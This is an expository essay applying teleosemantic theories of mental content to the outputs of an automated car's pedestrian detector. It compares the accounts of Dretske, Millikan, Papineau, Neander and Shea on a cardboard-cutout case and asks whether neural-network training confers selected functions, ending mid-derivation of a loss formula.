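# What the outputs of engineered perception modules mean: teleosemantic accounts and their use for verification

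## What does teleosemantics say, and why ask it of a detector?

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind that explain the content of representations, such as thoughts and signals, in terms of function. The content of a representation is what it means, and so the condition under which it is correct. Roughly, these theories hold that a state represents whatever it, or the system that produces or uses it, has the function of dealing with, and that history determines what that function is. Philosophers developed the idea for animals and people, but it might also fit the outputs of perception modules, which are engineered components that turn sensor data into statements about the surroundings.

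In a simple automated car, a camera feeds a detector, a neural network trained on labelled pictures. When the detector scores a patch of the image highly enough, it sends the symbol PEDESTRIAN and a position to the planner, which decides how the car moves. The planner then brakes to stop short of that position. A verifier (a person or program that proves things about software) examines the planner. Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second, starts braking half a second after the symbol arrives, and slows by 5 metres per second every second. It covers 5 metres before braking and 10 metres while braking, so the verifier can prove that the car stops short of any position more than 15 metres ahead.

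That theorem is about positions in a message. To conclude anything about people, the verifier has to assume that the symbol is true, meaning that whenever the planner receives PEDESTRIAN with a position, a pedestrian is at that position. (Missed pedestrians need another assumption, about what the absence of a symbol means.) Nobody can test the first assumption, or even state it properly, without a view on what the symbol means.

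The engineers' name for the output, PEDESTRIAN, matters only through the people who understand it. The planner would brake in the same way if the engineers had named it 7. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains why philosophers don't want to stop at people's understanding. An English sentence may well mean what it does because speakers take it that way, but then something must give the speakers' own thoughts their meaning, and another layer of interpretation only postpones the problem. This regress is less of a worry for an engineered symbol, because people's thoughts can give it meaning. But the people who labelled the pictures, the designers and the users may have understood it differently.

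### Why correlation cannot say what the symbol means

A more physical answer is that the symbol means whatever sets it off. But if a roadside post sets it off at dusk, an engineer would record a false alarm, whereas on this answer the symbol would be correct, because the post is one of the things it means.

On the simplest causal theory, there was no false alarm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes this theory as holding that a state represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F causes every state of that type. Posts at dusk also cause PEDESTRIAN, so its content can't be "a pedestrian is there". The closest content the theory allows is "a pedestrian or a post at dusk is there", which is correct because a post is there. If, say, a statue causes the next false alarm, the content widens again to include it,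 so the theory never counts any output as an error.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous and named it the disjunction problem, because the symbol's content ends up containing an "or". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) illustrates it for machine-learning researchers with a horse that, in poor light, triggers the activation that dogs usually trigger. The paper adds that a dog is only one point on a causal path that also includes the reflected light and the image on the retina, and that correlation doesn't pick out one of them as the thing represented. The problem is worse in the car. If the network is deterministic, the symbol correlates perfectly with a certain set of pixel patterns and only imperfectly with pedestrians, so going by strength of correlation alone, we should conclude that it means the pixels.

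One way to patch the causal theory is to count only the most frequent cause. A case from Papineau tells against this, although he uses it for another purpose. Vervet monkeys have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. He imagines, without claiming it is true, that they are so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes prompt the great majority of "eagle" calls. Such caution makes sense because a missed eagle may be fatal and a needless glance upward does little harm. By the frequency rule, the call would mean "cloud", which seems plainly wrong. A detector with a low threshold is in a similar position, because its designers may accept many needless stops to avoid hitting one person.

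One could instead count only what causes the symbol in good conditions, say in daylight with a clean lens. This is more promising, but we can't define good conditions as the ones in which the detector gets it right, since getting it right is what we are trying to explain. Fodor's own solution was that posts trigger the state only because pedestrians do, and not the other way round (the encyclopedia's entry *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces its development), but teleosemanticists chose a different one.

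### From function to error

Teleosemantic theories start from what a thing is for, which they call its selected or etiological function. For example, the philosopher Justin Garson reports that the leading explanation of why zebras have stripes is that stripes deter biting flies. On this explanation, deterring flies is the function of stripes because it is why zebras have them. Other effects of stripes, such as looking good in photographs, are not their function.

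Karen Neander gave an influential definition of proper function in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991). The proper function of an organism's part is whatever parts of that type did that helped the organism's ancestors, or their relatives, leave descendants, and thereby led natural selection to favour the genes behind the part. Ancestral hearts pumped blood and also thumped, but the heart's proper function is to pump blood because only the pumping helped in this way.

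Ruth Millikan, whose version of the theory is probably the best known, adds the condition in *Biofunctions* that items with the trait must have won out over actual competitors that lacked it, and must have done so because of what the trait did. It isn't enough that an effect helps to bring about the next item of the same kind, because every stage in any repeating cycle does that.

Something can have a function of this sort without being able to perform it. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that won't open a can is still for opening cans (Millikan, 1989). *In Defense of Proper Functions*, the source of both examples, contrasts this with Robert Cummins's account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system that interests us. Clouds in the water cycle have the function of making rain in Cummins's sense,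 but a cloud that yields no rain hasn't malfunctioned, because clouds have no purpose. Similarly, a list of the detector's present dispositions would include firing at posts at dusk, but it wouldn't show that this is a failure.

Because Millikan bases function on history, she openly accepts a counterintuitive result. If molecules came together by accident into an exact double of a person, the double's heart would have no function. Similarly, suppose a file of random numbers happened to match the trained network's weights bit for bit. It would drive the car identically, but unless someone had chosen it for the job, its outputs would have no function, and no test of its behaviour could reveal the difference.

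The next step ties content to function, most clearly in Fred Dretske's version. He began with indication, a strict correlation in which a state indicates a condition only if, given the state and fixed background circumstances, the condition is certain to hold. False indication is therefore impossible. If there is only a post, PEDESTRIAN doesn't indicate a pedestrian at all. So in 1986 Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Things can fail to perform their functions, which leaves room for error. Suppose PEDESTRIAN has the function of indicating a pedestrian at the given position. At dusk, in front of the post, its content is still "a pedestrian is there", and the output is false because only the post is there.

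One of Dretske's examples, retold by Feser (2010), is a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. We still take the ring to mean that somebody pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. But the bell has this function only because people gave it one. Dretske wanted functions that didn't depend on anybody's purposes, so he turned to bacteria. A pedestrian detector looks more like the doorbell, since its function also comes from people.

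### Producer, consumer and the beaver's splash

Something can have a function without representing anything, as a heart does. Millikan adds that a representation stands between a producer that generates it and a consumer that responds to it, and that selection or learning has shaped the producer and consumer to work together.

Her standard example is the beaver that smacks its tail on the water at a sign of danger. The splashing beaver is the producer, and the nearby beavers that dive for cover when they hear the splash are the consumers. We work out what the splash means by asking what had to be true on the past occasions when diving in response to a splash helped ancestral beavers survive. Diving helped only when there was danger near that place at about that time, and otherwise wasted energy, so the splash means that there is danger here and now.

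Millikan calls circumstances like these Normal conditions. They explain how a function was performed on the occasions that kept the kind in existence, and they need not be common. Papineau illustrates the general point with sperm, whose function is to fertilize eggs even though nearly all of them die without doing so. If nine in ten splashes were responses to drifting logs, a splash would still mean danger, provided that the remaining splashes kept enough beavers alive.

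The example also shows how one signal can belong to a system. A splash at another place means danger at that place, so a simple rule maps each possible splash to the state of affairs it stands for. PEDESTRIAN with a position works the same way, since changing the position in the message changes where a pedestrian has to be for the message to be true. The detector would be the producer and the planner the consumer. Both can be inside one car, since Papineau treats a monkey's visual system and its motor control as producer and consumer. Versions of the theory differ on how much the producer and the consumer each contribute to content.

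The tail slap of real beavers is harder to interpret than the philosophical example suggests. The Texas Parks and Wildlife Department describes it as a warning, but notes that some observers also think it may express anger or be meant to frighten the predator off. If the habit survived only because it scared predators, then on Millikan's theory the slap would not be a message to other beavers. Ascriptions of content in teleosemantics are hypotheses about history, and they can be wrong like any others. The historical record is at least far better for a trained network than for beavers.

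### Whether a state represents at all

Whether a state has any content is a different question from which content it has, though the two are easy to confuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a full theory must answer both, and the debate has mostly concentrated on the second. Millikan (1991), in *Compare and Contrast Dretske, Fodor, and Millikan on Teleosemantics*, gives the reason for keeping them apart: a state can fail to be a true representation because it is false or because it is not a representation at all.

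Many states of the car correlate with things around it without representing them. For example, its processor may run warmer in crowded streets because it has more to compute. Its temperature then correlates with pedestrians, but if no component uses the temperature as a sign of pedestrians, a warm processor on an empty road is not a mistake about anything. PEDESTRIAN is a much better candidate for a representation, because the planner acts on it. But Millikan requires more than one component sending a signal to another. The components must also have functions of the right kind, and whether training or design supplies such functions has to be argued.

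Whether the detector's symbol has content matters to the verifier. If it does, "the symbol is true" is a factual assumption, and it is false when the detector produces the symbol in response to a post at dusk. If it doesn't, that output is merely unwanted, and the assumption is shorthand for the verifier's own stipulation that these outputs shall coincide with pedestrians. A proof can use the assumption in either sense, but the verifier can be wrong about what the symbol means only if it has content.

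### A theory made for organisms

Teleosemantics dates from the mid-1980s. The essay *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* credits Millikan's work of 1984 and Papineau's of 1984 and 1987, and contrasts them with theories based on correlation, which were more popular at the time. Papineau's own list of the first works adds Dretske's from 1986 and 1988, and a 1984 piece by Fodor, who later abandoned the idea.

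Teleosemanticists wanted to explain how the inner states of a wholly physical creature could be about anything. The functions they appeal to can't rest on anyone's intentions, because intentions are already about things and the explanation would be circular. An engineer asking what a detector's PEDESTRIAN output means has a less ambitious question, so the answer may appeal to the designers' intentions.

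As it stands, Neander's definition doesn't apply to a neural network, because it refers to ancestors and genes. Millikan's is broader, since she wanted one notion of function to cover tools, words and customs as well as organs. She used "biological" loosely in the title of her 1984 book, *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories*. She also allows derived functions, which a new item gets from whatever produced it. So there is some precedent for extending the theory beyond living things, though applying it to a braking car is still an extrapolation from cases like the beaver.

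Teleosemanticists do not intend their talk of functions and failures to imply duties. Millikan chose "proper" for its older sense of "one's own" and says she did not intend it as a term of evaluation. She uses "norm" for any measure from which actual things can depart, so an average counts as a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the theory may all agree that no "ought" follows from a function without further premises. "The detector failed to perform its function at dusk" is therefore a description. Concluding that the manufacturer ought to retrain the detector, or that the car ought to stay parked after sunset, requires a further premise, such as a safety standard or a promise to the buyer.

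## What does a detector's output mean on the main versions of the theory?

Teleosemanticists disagree about whether the producer's function or the consumer's fixes content, and about how to derive a condition in the world from that function. For a detector, the answers determine which outputs are false.

Suppose a life-size cardboard cutout of a man is standing in the road 20 metres ahead of a car, with no people nearby. The car's detector outputs PEDESTRIAN with that position, the planner brakes, and the car stops 5 metres short of the cutout. An engineer would record a false alarm, meaning that the output disagrees with the reference answer, but whether the output was false depends on what it meant.

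Dretske, Millikan, Papineau, Neander and, more recently, Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, have each proposed a condition for content. They worked mostly with animals in mind, so the verdicts below on the cutout are extrapolations that they might not accept. The verdicts also depend on the detector and the planner having functions (it is disputed whether training can supply them), and on the engineers having kept the present versions of both because they stopped the car from hitting people. They also require that no cutouts turned up during development, and that this one looks so much like a man that the network responds to it as it would to him.

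### The object or the light

On Dretske's account, PEDESTRIAN means whatever it has the function of indicating. Dretske noticed that a history of selection may not single out one such thing, so the obvious answer, pedestrians, may not be the only one. His example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is an ocean bacterium that has to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside it, called magnetosomes, pull it towards magnetic north, which leads it down into sediment that contains little oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it up to its death instead.

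When a bar magnet steers a bacterium away from oxygen-free sediment, the bacterium seems to have made a mistake. It has made one if its internal magnets have the function of indicating that sediment. If their function is to indicate the local magnetic field, they worked correctly, because the bar magnet had changed the field. Selection couldn't favour one of these functions without the other, since the magnets indicated the sediment by indicating the field. Adding a light sensor wouldn't settle what the bacterium's inner state indicates, because we could then say that it indicates "magnetic north or dim light".

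Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, and it also applies to the detector. To the extent that PEDESTRIAN indicated people during development, it did so by indicating patterns of light on the camera. The output at the cutout is false if its function is to indicate a person, but true if its function is to indicate the sort of light that people reflect, because the cardboard reflects that sort of light too. Adding a laser scanner would not solve the problem, because the function could then be to indicate either that sort of light or the sort of laser echoes that people produce.

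In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature has states with determinate content only if it can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distant thing. For such a creature, there is no fixed list of nearer stimuli that the state could have the function of indicating. A network whose weights no longer change doesn't qualify, because the set of pixel patterns that trigger its symbol is fixed, though enormous. A detector that the manufacturer retrained every month on new roads might come closer. However, philosophers dispute whether the proposal works even for animals, and it seems to rule out error in any innate sensory system. Dretske had apparently dropped it as a general requirement by 1988. His account therefore leaves undetermined what the detector's output at the cutout means.

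Millikan avoids the problem by starting from the consumer. On her account, a signal means whatever it has to correspond to, under a systematic rule, for its consumer to perform its function in the Normal way. Light doesn't feed a frog, but it could still seem to explain the frog's success because it helps to cause the signal. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, makes explicit the step that excludes light: we hold the presence of the signal fixed and ask what else explained the consumer's success. If we hold fixed that a detector sent PEDESTRIAN, braking was worthwhile in the past because there was a person in the road, and the light that caused the signal adds nothing to that explanation.

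Her condition is also easier to meet than Dretske's strict indication, which would need background conditions that exclude cutouts, shop dummies and everything else that looks like a person.

Neander bases a representation's content on the system that produces it. In her later work, a perceptual state R means that C is present if selection favoured the perceptual system for producing R in response to C, where responding to C involves being caused by it. This condition alone would also allow R to mean the light that prey reflects, since a visual system responds to prey by responding to that light. She therefore adds a second condition: where selection favoured responses both to C and to something nearer on the causal path, it must have favoured responses to the nearer thing as a means of responding to C, and not the other way round. The engineers wanted a network that responded to certain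 pixels as a means of responding to things in the road, not the reverse, so PEDESTRIAN is about something in the road.

Some critics doubt that this clause fits with the rest of her theory, and Shea objects that it is a special-purpose addition. Even if the clause works, it determines only how far away the represented thing is. The cardboard is in the road too, so we still need to know which properties of the thing ahead the symbol represents.

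### Frog food, or something small, dark and moving

A frog darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. This is often an insect, but a healthy frog will also snap at a drifting speck of dirt. The frog's visual system produces a signal, and the mechanism that moves its head and tongue consumes that signal.

Millikan derives the signal's content from what the tongue mechanism is for. Ancestral mechanisms of this kind spread because they supplied food, which they did when there was food at the place and time of the signal. So the signal means "there is frog food there now" rather than "fly", and it is false when a speck of dirt triggers it.

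On Neander's account, the signal's meaning depends on what selection could have favoured the visual system for responding to. The system doesn't respond to nutritional value, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that ancestral frogs never had. The signal therefore means roughly that something small, dark and moving is there, which is true of the speck of dirt. The signal can still be false, though in fewer cases than on Millikan's account. It would be false if something large and looming triggered it, and frogs with damage to a brain region called the thalamus do try to catch an experimenter's hand or their own limbs.

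Critics complain that Millikan's method yields too much content. An infected fly could make the frog ill, and a crow standing nearby could kill it. Ancestral frogs benefited only when neither was the case, so the signal ought to mean "uninfected food with no crow about", and the list could go on. Millikan replies that the signal could mean this only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that match so specific a situation. For that, it would have to be sensitive to something at the eye that carried information about infections and crows, and there is no such thing. (Oxygen and gravity call for a different answer, since they are present whether or not the signal occurs. Working brakes raise a similar question for the car.)

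Her reply deals better with the crow than with the infection. A small, dark, moving thing raises the probability of food and also of *uninfected* food, so on a loose notion of information it carries some information about both. The reply also brings the producer's sensitivity back into a theory that seemed to rest on the consumer. The encyclopedia leaves open whether this departs from her original view.

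Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a harder case for Millikan's theory. These imaginary creatures are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an inner state that red things cause and that they enjoy being in. Those with the mutation climb hills at dawn to see the red sunrise, and so escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. The state means "red" on Neander's theory and something like "no snorf this way" on Millikan's, although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts this result. She distinguishes the properties that a state represents from those that cause it, and asks how else a tortoise could represent food as food, given that nutritiousness is invisible.

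Papineau suspects that we say "red" because we imagine the kimu with a visual system that serves many purposes, such as finding apples or avoiding blood. He agrees that a state with all those uses might mean "red". But if the state only ever moves the kimu away from snorf, he sees nothing odd in saying it is about snorf. The simple car's PEDESTRIAN symbol is more like this single-purpose state, because the planner uses it only for braking.

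Neander has another argument that doesn't rely on intuitions about imaginary animals. Mainstream theories of vision hold that a visual system represents an object's surface features first, and only then the deeper properties that matter for survival. On Millikan's account, the frog's visual system seems to skip the first stage and represent only "frog food". The description "small, dark and moving" is more useful for explaining how the frog's visual system picks things out.

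Shea replies that this explains something else. Scientists who study toads ask how the animal uses visible features to track prey, and that question requires separating what is represented from the features used to recognise it. "Small, dark and moving" also poorly explains why a toad fares badly among small, dark, moving things that aren't flies, because by that standard all its signals are true. This seems right, but it doesn't refute Neander, who set out to explain perception, not success in feeding. An engineer debugging the network may want Neander's kind of content, while a verifier who wants to know when braking helps will want Millikan's.

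### How far along the chain of effects?

"Frog food" is only one of several things the frog's signal might mean. The frog catches an insect, swallows it, digests it, absorbs the nutrients and eventually leaves more offspring. Since each step helped its ancestors, the signal might instead mean "flying insect", "stomach filler", "nutrient source" or even "reproduction enhancer".

Papineau chooses between these using the idea of a specific function, which he borrows from Neander. A component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce, at the level of analysis where it first appears as a single unit. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. Circulating oxygen is a function it shares with the lungs, and if they fail, the heart is not at fault. In the same way, the prey-catching system isn't at fault if the frog catches an insect and then can't swallow it,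 so the system's specific function is to catch flying insects.

Papineau's general formula applies when a consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and the system made up of producer and consumer has the specific function of achieving an end E. R then means C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. Snapping the tongue in some direction catches a flying insect if there is one in that direction, so the frog's signal means that there is a flying insect there. Papineau used to think that the signal had no determinate content, because we could equally well regard it as part of a prey-digesting system. By 2016 he had changed his mind, because we first identify the signal when we analyse the prey-catching system into its parts.

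Shea doesn't require a division into producer and consumer because, in brains at least, many parts feed into one another and a single consumer for each signal is hard to find. He starts from what the whole system achieves, which he calls its task functions. An outcome is a task function if it meets two requirements. First, the system must produce it robustly, across a range of inputs and circumstances. Second, natural selection, learning from feedback or a contribution to the organism's own survival must have stabilised it, or someone must have designed the system to produce it. Shea sets designed systems aside for most of the book because their functions depend on the designers' minds, but the design option suits a car.

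The system's internal parts must also have relations to the world that the system can exploit, which for a detector means correlations. According to Shea, a part represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays an *unmediated* role in explaining how the system achieves its task functions, meaning that the explanation doesn't depend on a further correlation. The frog's signal correlates with small, dark things, but this explains how the frog gets fed only if we add that small, dark things are often flies, whereas the signal's correlation with flies explains it directly. So the signal represents something "flyish". Shea uses this word because nothing in such a simple system separates "fly" from "flying nutritious object".

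One of his examples resembles a detector. He imagines that a small neural network called ALCOVE has learned to sort objects into box A or box B by category. Training replaced the connection weights that led to incorrect sorting and kept those that led to correct sorting, which makes correct sorting a task function. On his account, the input nodes represent visible features, the middle-layer nodes represent individual objects, and the output nodes represent categories. If the same holds for a pedestrian detector, earlier layers might represent outlines and limbs while the final output represents a person. The detector would then represent Neander's surface features in its earlier layers, but they would not be the content of PEDESTRIAN.

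### The verdicts on the cutout

The engineers kept the planner because braking at PEDESTRIAN stopped the car from hitting people, which it did when a person was at the stated position. On Millikan's account, PEDESTRIAN with a position therefore means that a person is there, so the output at the cutout is false. The rule also covers positions that never came up during development, just as a honeybee's dance at an angle no bee has danced before still indicates nectar in a particular direction.

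Now suppose a child runs into the road two metres in front of the cutout while the car is already braking. The car stops in time, so the planner has succeeded, but only by accident, because the output was still false. *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation* (Mendelovici, 2016) retells Millikan's example of a chameleon that fails to match its surroundings, until a passer-by takes pity on it and moves it to a surface that it does match. Its skin then matches what it sits on, but not in the way that explains why chameleons change colour.

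Papineau's formula gives the same result if we choose the right end. Braking makes the car stop short of the position, so the car doesn't hit a person, so nobody gets hurt, so the manufacturer avoids a lawsuit. The right end is to avoid hitting a person, because Papineau counts only advantageous effects as functions and this is the first one in the chain. Stopping comes earlier, but a stop on an empty road is wasted effort, like a monkey's upward glance at a cloud. If stopping were the end, braking would achieve it at an empty position too, and the symbol's truth would have nothing to do with people. The condition that ensures braking achieves the right end is roughly that a person is at the position, and this condition fails when only a cutout is there.

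On Shea's account, we compare the correlations that PEDESTRIAN carries. It correlates with things that look human, but this explains how the car avoids hitting people only if we add that most such things are people. Its correlation with people explains this directly. Shea also offers a rough test, which is to find the correlation that would most improve the system's performance if it were stronger and most damage it if it were weaker. Suppose that 1,000 people step into the road during testing and the detector reports 980 of them, all with an ordinary human outline. Of the 20 it misses, 5 have this outline and 15 don't, because they are crouching or carrying something large. The detector would report 985 of the 1,000 if PEDESTRIAN correlated perfectly with human outlines, and all of them if it correlated perfectly with people. So the test favours "a person is there", and the output at the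 cutout is false. Shea allows that a representation can be false because the surroundings are unhelpful, even when every component works as designed.

On Neander's account, by contrast, the detector's output for the cardboard cutout is correct. The detector responds to a configuration of visible features such as a head, limbs and an upright body. It responds the same way to a living person and a cutout that look the same, so the engineers can't have chosen it for its sensitivity to the difference. PEDESTRIAN then means something like "a thing that looks human is there", which is true of the cutout. The output would still be incorrect for the roadside post that triggered the symbol at dusk, as long as the engineers chose the detector for responding to more than a tall, narrow shape. If they had included cutouts in training and kept only networks that told them apart from people, the content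 would be narrower and the output for the cutout could be incorrect.

The position in the message may be harder for Neander to explain. The philosopher Todd Ganson argues that she can't account for representations of distance based on cues that are statistically but not causally linked to distance. If a detector had learned to judge distance from such cues, the positions it sent would be hard to interpret on her theory.

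| Account | What fixes the content | What PEDESTRIAN means | Output at the cutout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske | What the symbol has the function of indicating | A person, or the light that people reflect | Undetermined |
| Millikan | What the symbol must correspond to for the planner to do its job in the Normal way | A person is there | Incorrect |
| Papineau | What ensures that braking achieves the braking system's specific function | A person is there | Incorrect |
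| Neander | What selection favoured the detector for responding to, with distant causes taking precedence over nearer ones | Something that looks human is there | Correct |
| Shea | The correlation that directly explains how the car achieves its task functions | A person is there | Incorrect |

The three verdicts of "incorrect" depend on the assumption that the braking is there to protect people. If the engineers had kept the system because it stopped the car from hitting solid objects of any kind, then by the same reasoning the output would mean "a solid object is there". On the accounts of Millikan, Papineau and Shea, the output at the cutout would then be correct, even though the detector, the planner and the cardboard were unchanged.

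### Is "teleosemantics says" precise enough?

The general theory isn't precise enough to settle the case of the cutout, since respectable versions of it disagree. What Neander calls "high church" theories, such as Millikan's, Papineau's and Shea's, tie content to what makes behaviour succeed. "Low church" theories, such as her own, tie it to what the system can discriminate.

The high-church version still leaves some indeterminacy. Artiga distinguishes "horizontal" indeterminacy, about how far along the causal path the represented thing lies, from "vertical" indeterminacy, about which of its properties the signal represents. He grants that Millikan solves the horizontal problem but denies that she solves the vertical one. In his example, a dragonfly's neurons respond to a mosquito. The mosquito is nutritious, small enough and free of poison, and each of these properties helps explain why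 catching it benefited the dragonfly, so Millikan's theory doesn't settle which one the neurons represent.

The same problem arises when a deer triggers the car's symbol. Suppose that during development, people were the only things the car was right to stop for. Then "a person is there" and "something worth stopping for is there" explain the planner's past successes about equally well, but in the case of the deer, the first would be false and the second true. Shea accepts this kind of indeterminacy in simple systems and expects less of it in systems with more interacting parts.

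Others try to remove it. Nicholas Agar includes every property that helped to cause the selection, so that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food". By analogy, PEDESTRIAN would mean "a person who looks human is there", and the output would be false when the detector correctly picked out a child in a dinosaur costume. Artiga prefers the properties that explain why the others tend to occur together. Being human explains why a human outline, a walking pace and a soft body usually occur together, so PEDESTRIAN would probably mean "a human being is there", and an output triggered by the deer would be false.

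Shea objects to this kind of proposal with the example of a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools, almost all of them inside pitcher plants. The plants explain why the sights and smells that guide the frog occur together, but spawning succeeds wherever there is a suitable pool. Shea concludes that the frog represents water and not pitcher plants. The same objection would make "something worth stopping for" a possible meaning of the car detector's output again.

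A tester therefore can't use teleosemantics alone to decide whether the output at the deer is right or wrong. They would have to name a version of the theory and state what the braking is for, and with Shea's version even that might not be enough.

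## Does training a network count as selecting it for a function?

The verdicts on the cardboard cutout depend on the assumption that the detector has a function. Nobody writes down the rule by which a neural network tells a person from a post, so a selected function would have to come from training or from what people do with the network afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, teleosemanticists usually trace functions to natural selection or "some other similar process". Whether training is similar enough depends on how training works.

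### One step of training

In supervised training, a program compares a network's outputs with labels, the answers people gave for the same examples. One such network might receive a crop (a small piece of a picture) and estimate the probability that the crop shows a pedestrian.

The earlier layers turn the pixels into numbers. Suppose they produce only two, 1 and 2. The last layer multiplies these by weights of 0.5 and −0.25 and adds the results to get z = 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns z into a probability, here 0.5.

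An annotator has labelled this crop "pedestrian". The program uses a loss to measure the mismatch between the label and p, the probability the network assigns to "pedestrian". The loss is usually cross-entropy, which equals −ln p if the label is "pedestrian" and −ln(1 − p) if it isn't. Here p is 0.5, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.693.

The program then calculates how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each weight changed slightly. If y is 1 for the label "pedestrian" and 0 otherwise, the slope for each weight is (p − y) times the number it multiplies, so the slopes are −0.5 and −1. The program changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, say by a tenth of its slope, which makes the weights 0.55 and −0.15. Engineers call this gradient descent. If the same crop came up again, the network would output about 0.56 and the loss would be about 0.576. In a real network,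 the program also computes slopes for the earlier layers, working backwards from the last, and it may repeat the step millions of times with other crops.

### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Very little in this step looks like natural selection. There is only one network, it leaves no offspring, and its new weights overwrite the old ones. Millikan requires that items with a trait won out over actual competitors that lacked it, but no network with a first weight of 0.45 ever competed with the one whose first weight became 0.55.

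Another difference is that mutations are random, whereas training moves weights in the direction of lower loss. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) regard this as the crucial disanalogy in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, where they defend the view that training is a form of artificial selection. They argue that the difference is irrelevant to teleosemantics, because in both cases an optimization process creates a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

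The reply seems right that selection doesn't require random variation. Instead of calculating the slope of the loss, an engineer could make random changes to the weights and keep only those that lowered the loss. This would take far longer, but it would be selection by trial and error, and it might produce the same detector. It would be odd if the detector lacked a function just because the engineer calculated the changes instead of guessing them.

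But the appeal to optimization would also give functions to things that have none. A marble in a bowl rolls to the lowest point, and a physicist can describe this as minimizing its energy. Yet being at the bottom isn't the marble's function, and the marble hasn't malfunctioned if it gets stuck on a crumb. An item has a selected function only if it is there because of what earlier items of its kind did.

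Training can meet this condition, but only over more than one step. The program couldn't have chosen 0.55 for its past success, because that value hadn't been tried. In later steps, the network uses 0.55 to make predictions, and whether the weight stays near that value depends on how those predictions compare with the labels. Past effects therefore explain why a weight persisted, but not how it first got its value. Natural selection likewise explains why a mutation spread, but not why it occurred.

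Garson's theory of functions comes close to covering network training. He holds that a trait's function is whatever it did that led it to be differentially reproduced or retained within a population. Retention doesn't require copying. In a developing brain, for example, some connections between neurons persist while others are lost, depending on what they do. But Garson still requires a population, because otherwise the theory would assign functions too widely. It would wrongly count hardness as a function of rocks on a beach, because hard rocks outlast soft ones.

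Perhaps one network is a population of connections, even though it is not a population of networks. Training strengthens some connections and weakens others according to how they affect the loss. But they probably don't compete as connections in a brain do, since one update can strengthen them all, as it did both weights in the example above. Engineers sometimes delete a network's weakest connections after training, which is a closer parallel.

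Shea avoids the difficulty by treating learning from feedback as a source of functions in its own right. On his definition, an output can be a stabilized function of a system if producing it in the past helped, through learning, to dispose the system to produce it. This requires neither a population nor copying. The feedback need not have evolutionary significance either, since people will adjust their behaviour for money or for tokens they can exchange for it. Landau and Keren find Shea's theory useful for machine learning partly because it relaxes the evolutionary commitments of earlier versions of teleosemantics.

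Supervised training fits even this definition awkwardly, because it is more like correcting a mistake than rewarding a habit. A rat that gets food by pressing a lever then presses it more often. But the network output 0.5, and the update moved it towards 1, an output it had never produced for that crop.

Shea allows that an outcome close to the target can reinforce the disposition to reach the target, and that the bad consequences of not acting on a disposition can stabilize it. For example, a rat in a water maze learns to reach a submerged platform because it dislikes having to swim. The loss in supervised training is similar to the swimming, and an output further from the label leads to a larger correction. So on Shea's account, supervised training probably does confer functions, if we are a little generous about what counts as feedback.

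The main philosophical defence of content in language models has moved in the same direction. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) thought it unclear whether such models undergo the relevant kind of selection, and pointed to Shea's view that learning alone may be enough. By 2025, a revised version described training as selection *through* learning, which stabilizes the roles of a model's internal states. The journal version (2026) requires that a state have suitable causal and informational relations to the world, and that a history of selection have given it the function of carrying that information. It matters little whether we call this process "selection" or "learning", as long as we don't assume that training involves competitors or offspring.

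### Choosing and releasing versions

A particular detector ends up in a car because of its weight updates and, usually, because engineers chose it over other versions. They save several versions, from different starting weights or different points in training, and score them on labelled pictures not used in the updates, a step called validation. They keep the version with the best score and discard the others, which is uncontroversially selection among actual competitors. Validation also tests the weights that the last update produced, which have made no predictions during training.

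What this choice selects *for* depends on how the versions differ. Suppose versions A and B both find 970 of 1,000 labelled pedestrians in daylight. At night, A finds 700 of 1,000 and B finds 820, so the engineers keep B. They have selected B for its performance at night, because its performance in daylight gave them no reason to prefer it. If B also has the function of responding to people in daylight, that function must come from something other than this choice, most obviously the weight updates. Someone who denies that updates confer functions could instead say it comes from selecting B over versions from early in training that could barely find anyone, but only if the engineers actually compared B with them.

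Millikan's theory raises a further problem because it requires selection or learning to have shaped the producer and the consumer to work together. During training, the detector's output goes to the loss calculation, and there is no planner that could use it to brake a car. The same is true of validation if it uses stored images. So neither process alone seems able to give the symbol content that depends on what the planner needs.

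Releasing versions to the public can do this. A manufacturer copies the chosen version into thousands of cars and watches how they drive. Suppose it withdraws version 7 because cars running it failed to brake for people in wheelchairs, and reinstates version 6. Then version 6 is on the road partly because of how the detector and the planner together dealt with actual people, and labels played no part in the decision to reinstate it.

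Shea's theory might also accommodate this. He restricts functions based on a thing's own persistence to organisms, so a car's survival on the market doesn't give it a function in this way. But he deliberately words his evolutionary condition to include cultural transmission, and the copying of successful software could count as that.

Release is a slow and coarse filter, though. Manufacturers compare few versions this way, and they also withdraw software because it is expensive to run or makes passengers feel sick. Until a new version has a record of use, any function it has must come from training, validation or design.

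### What the loss rewards

If weight updates do confer a function, what is it? The loss gives a fairly exact answer.

Take a group of crops that look exactly alike, and suppose that a fraction q of them have the label "pedestrian". Since the crops are the same to the network, it must give them all the same output p. Its average loss on the group is

L(p) = −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

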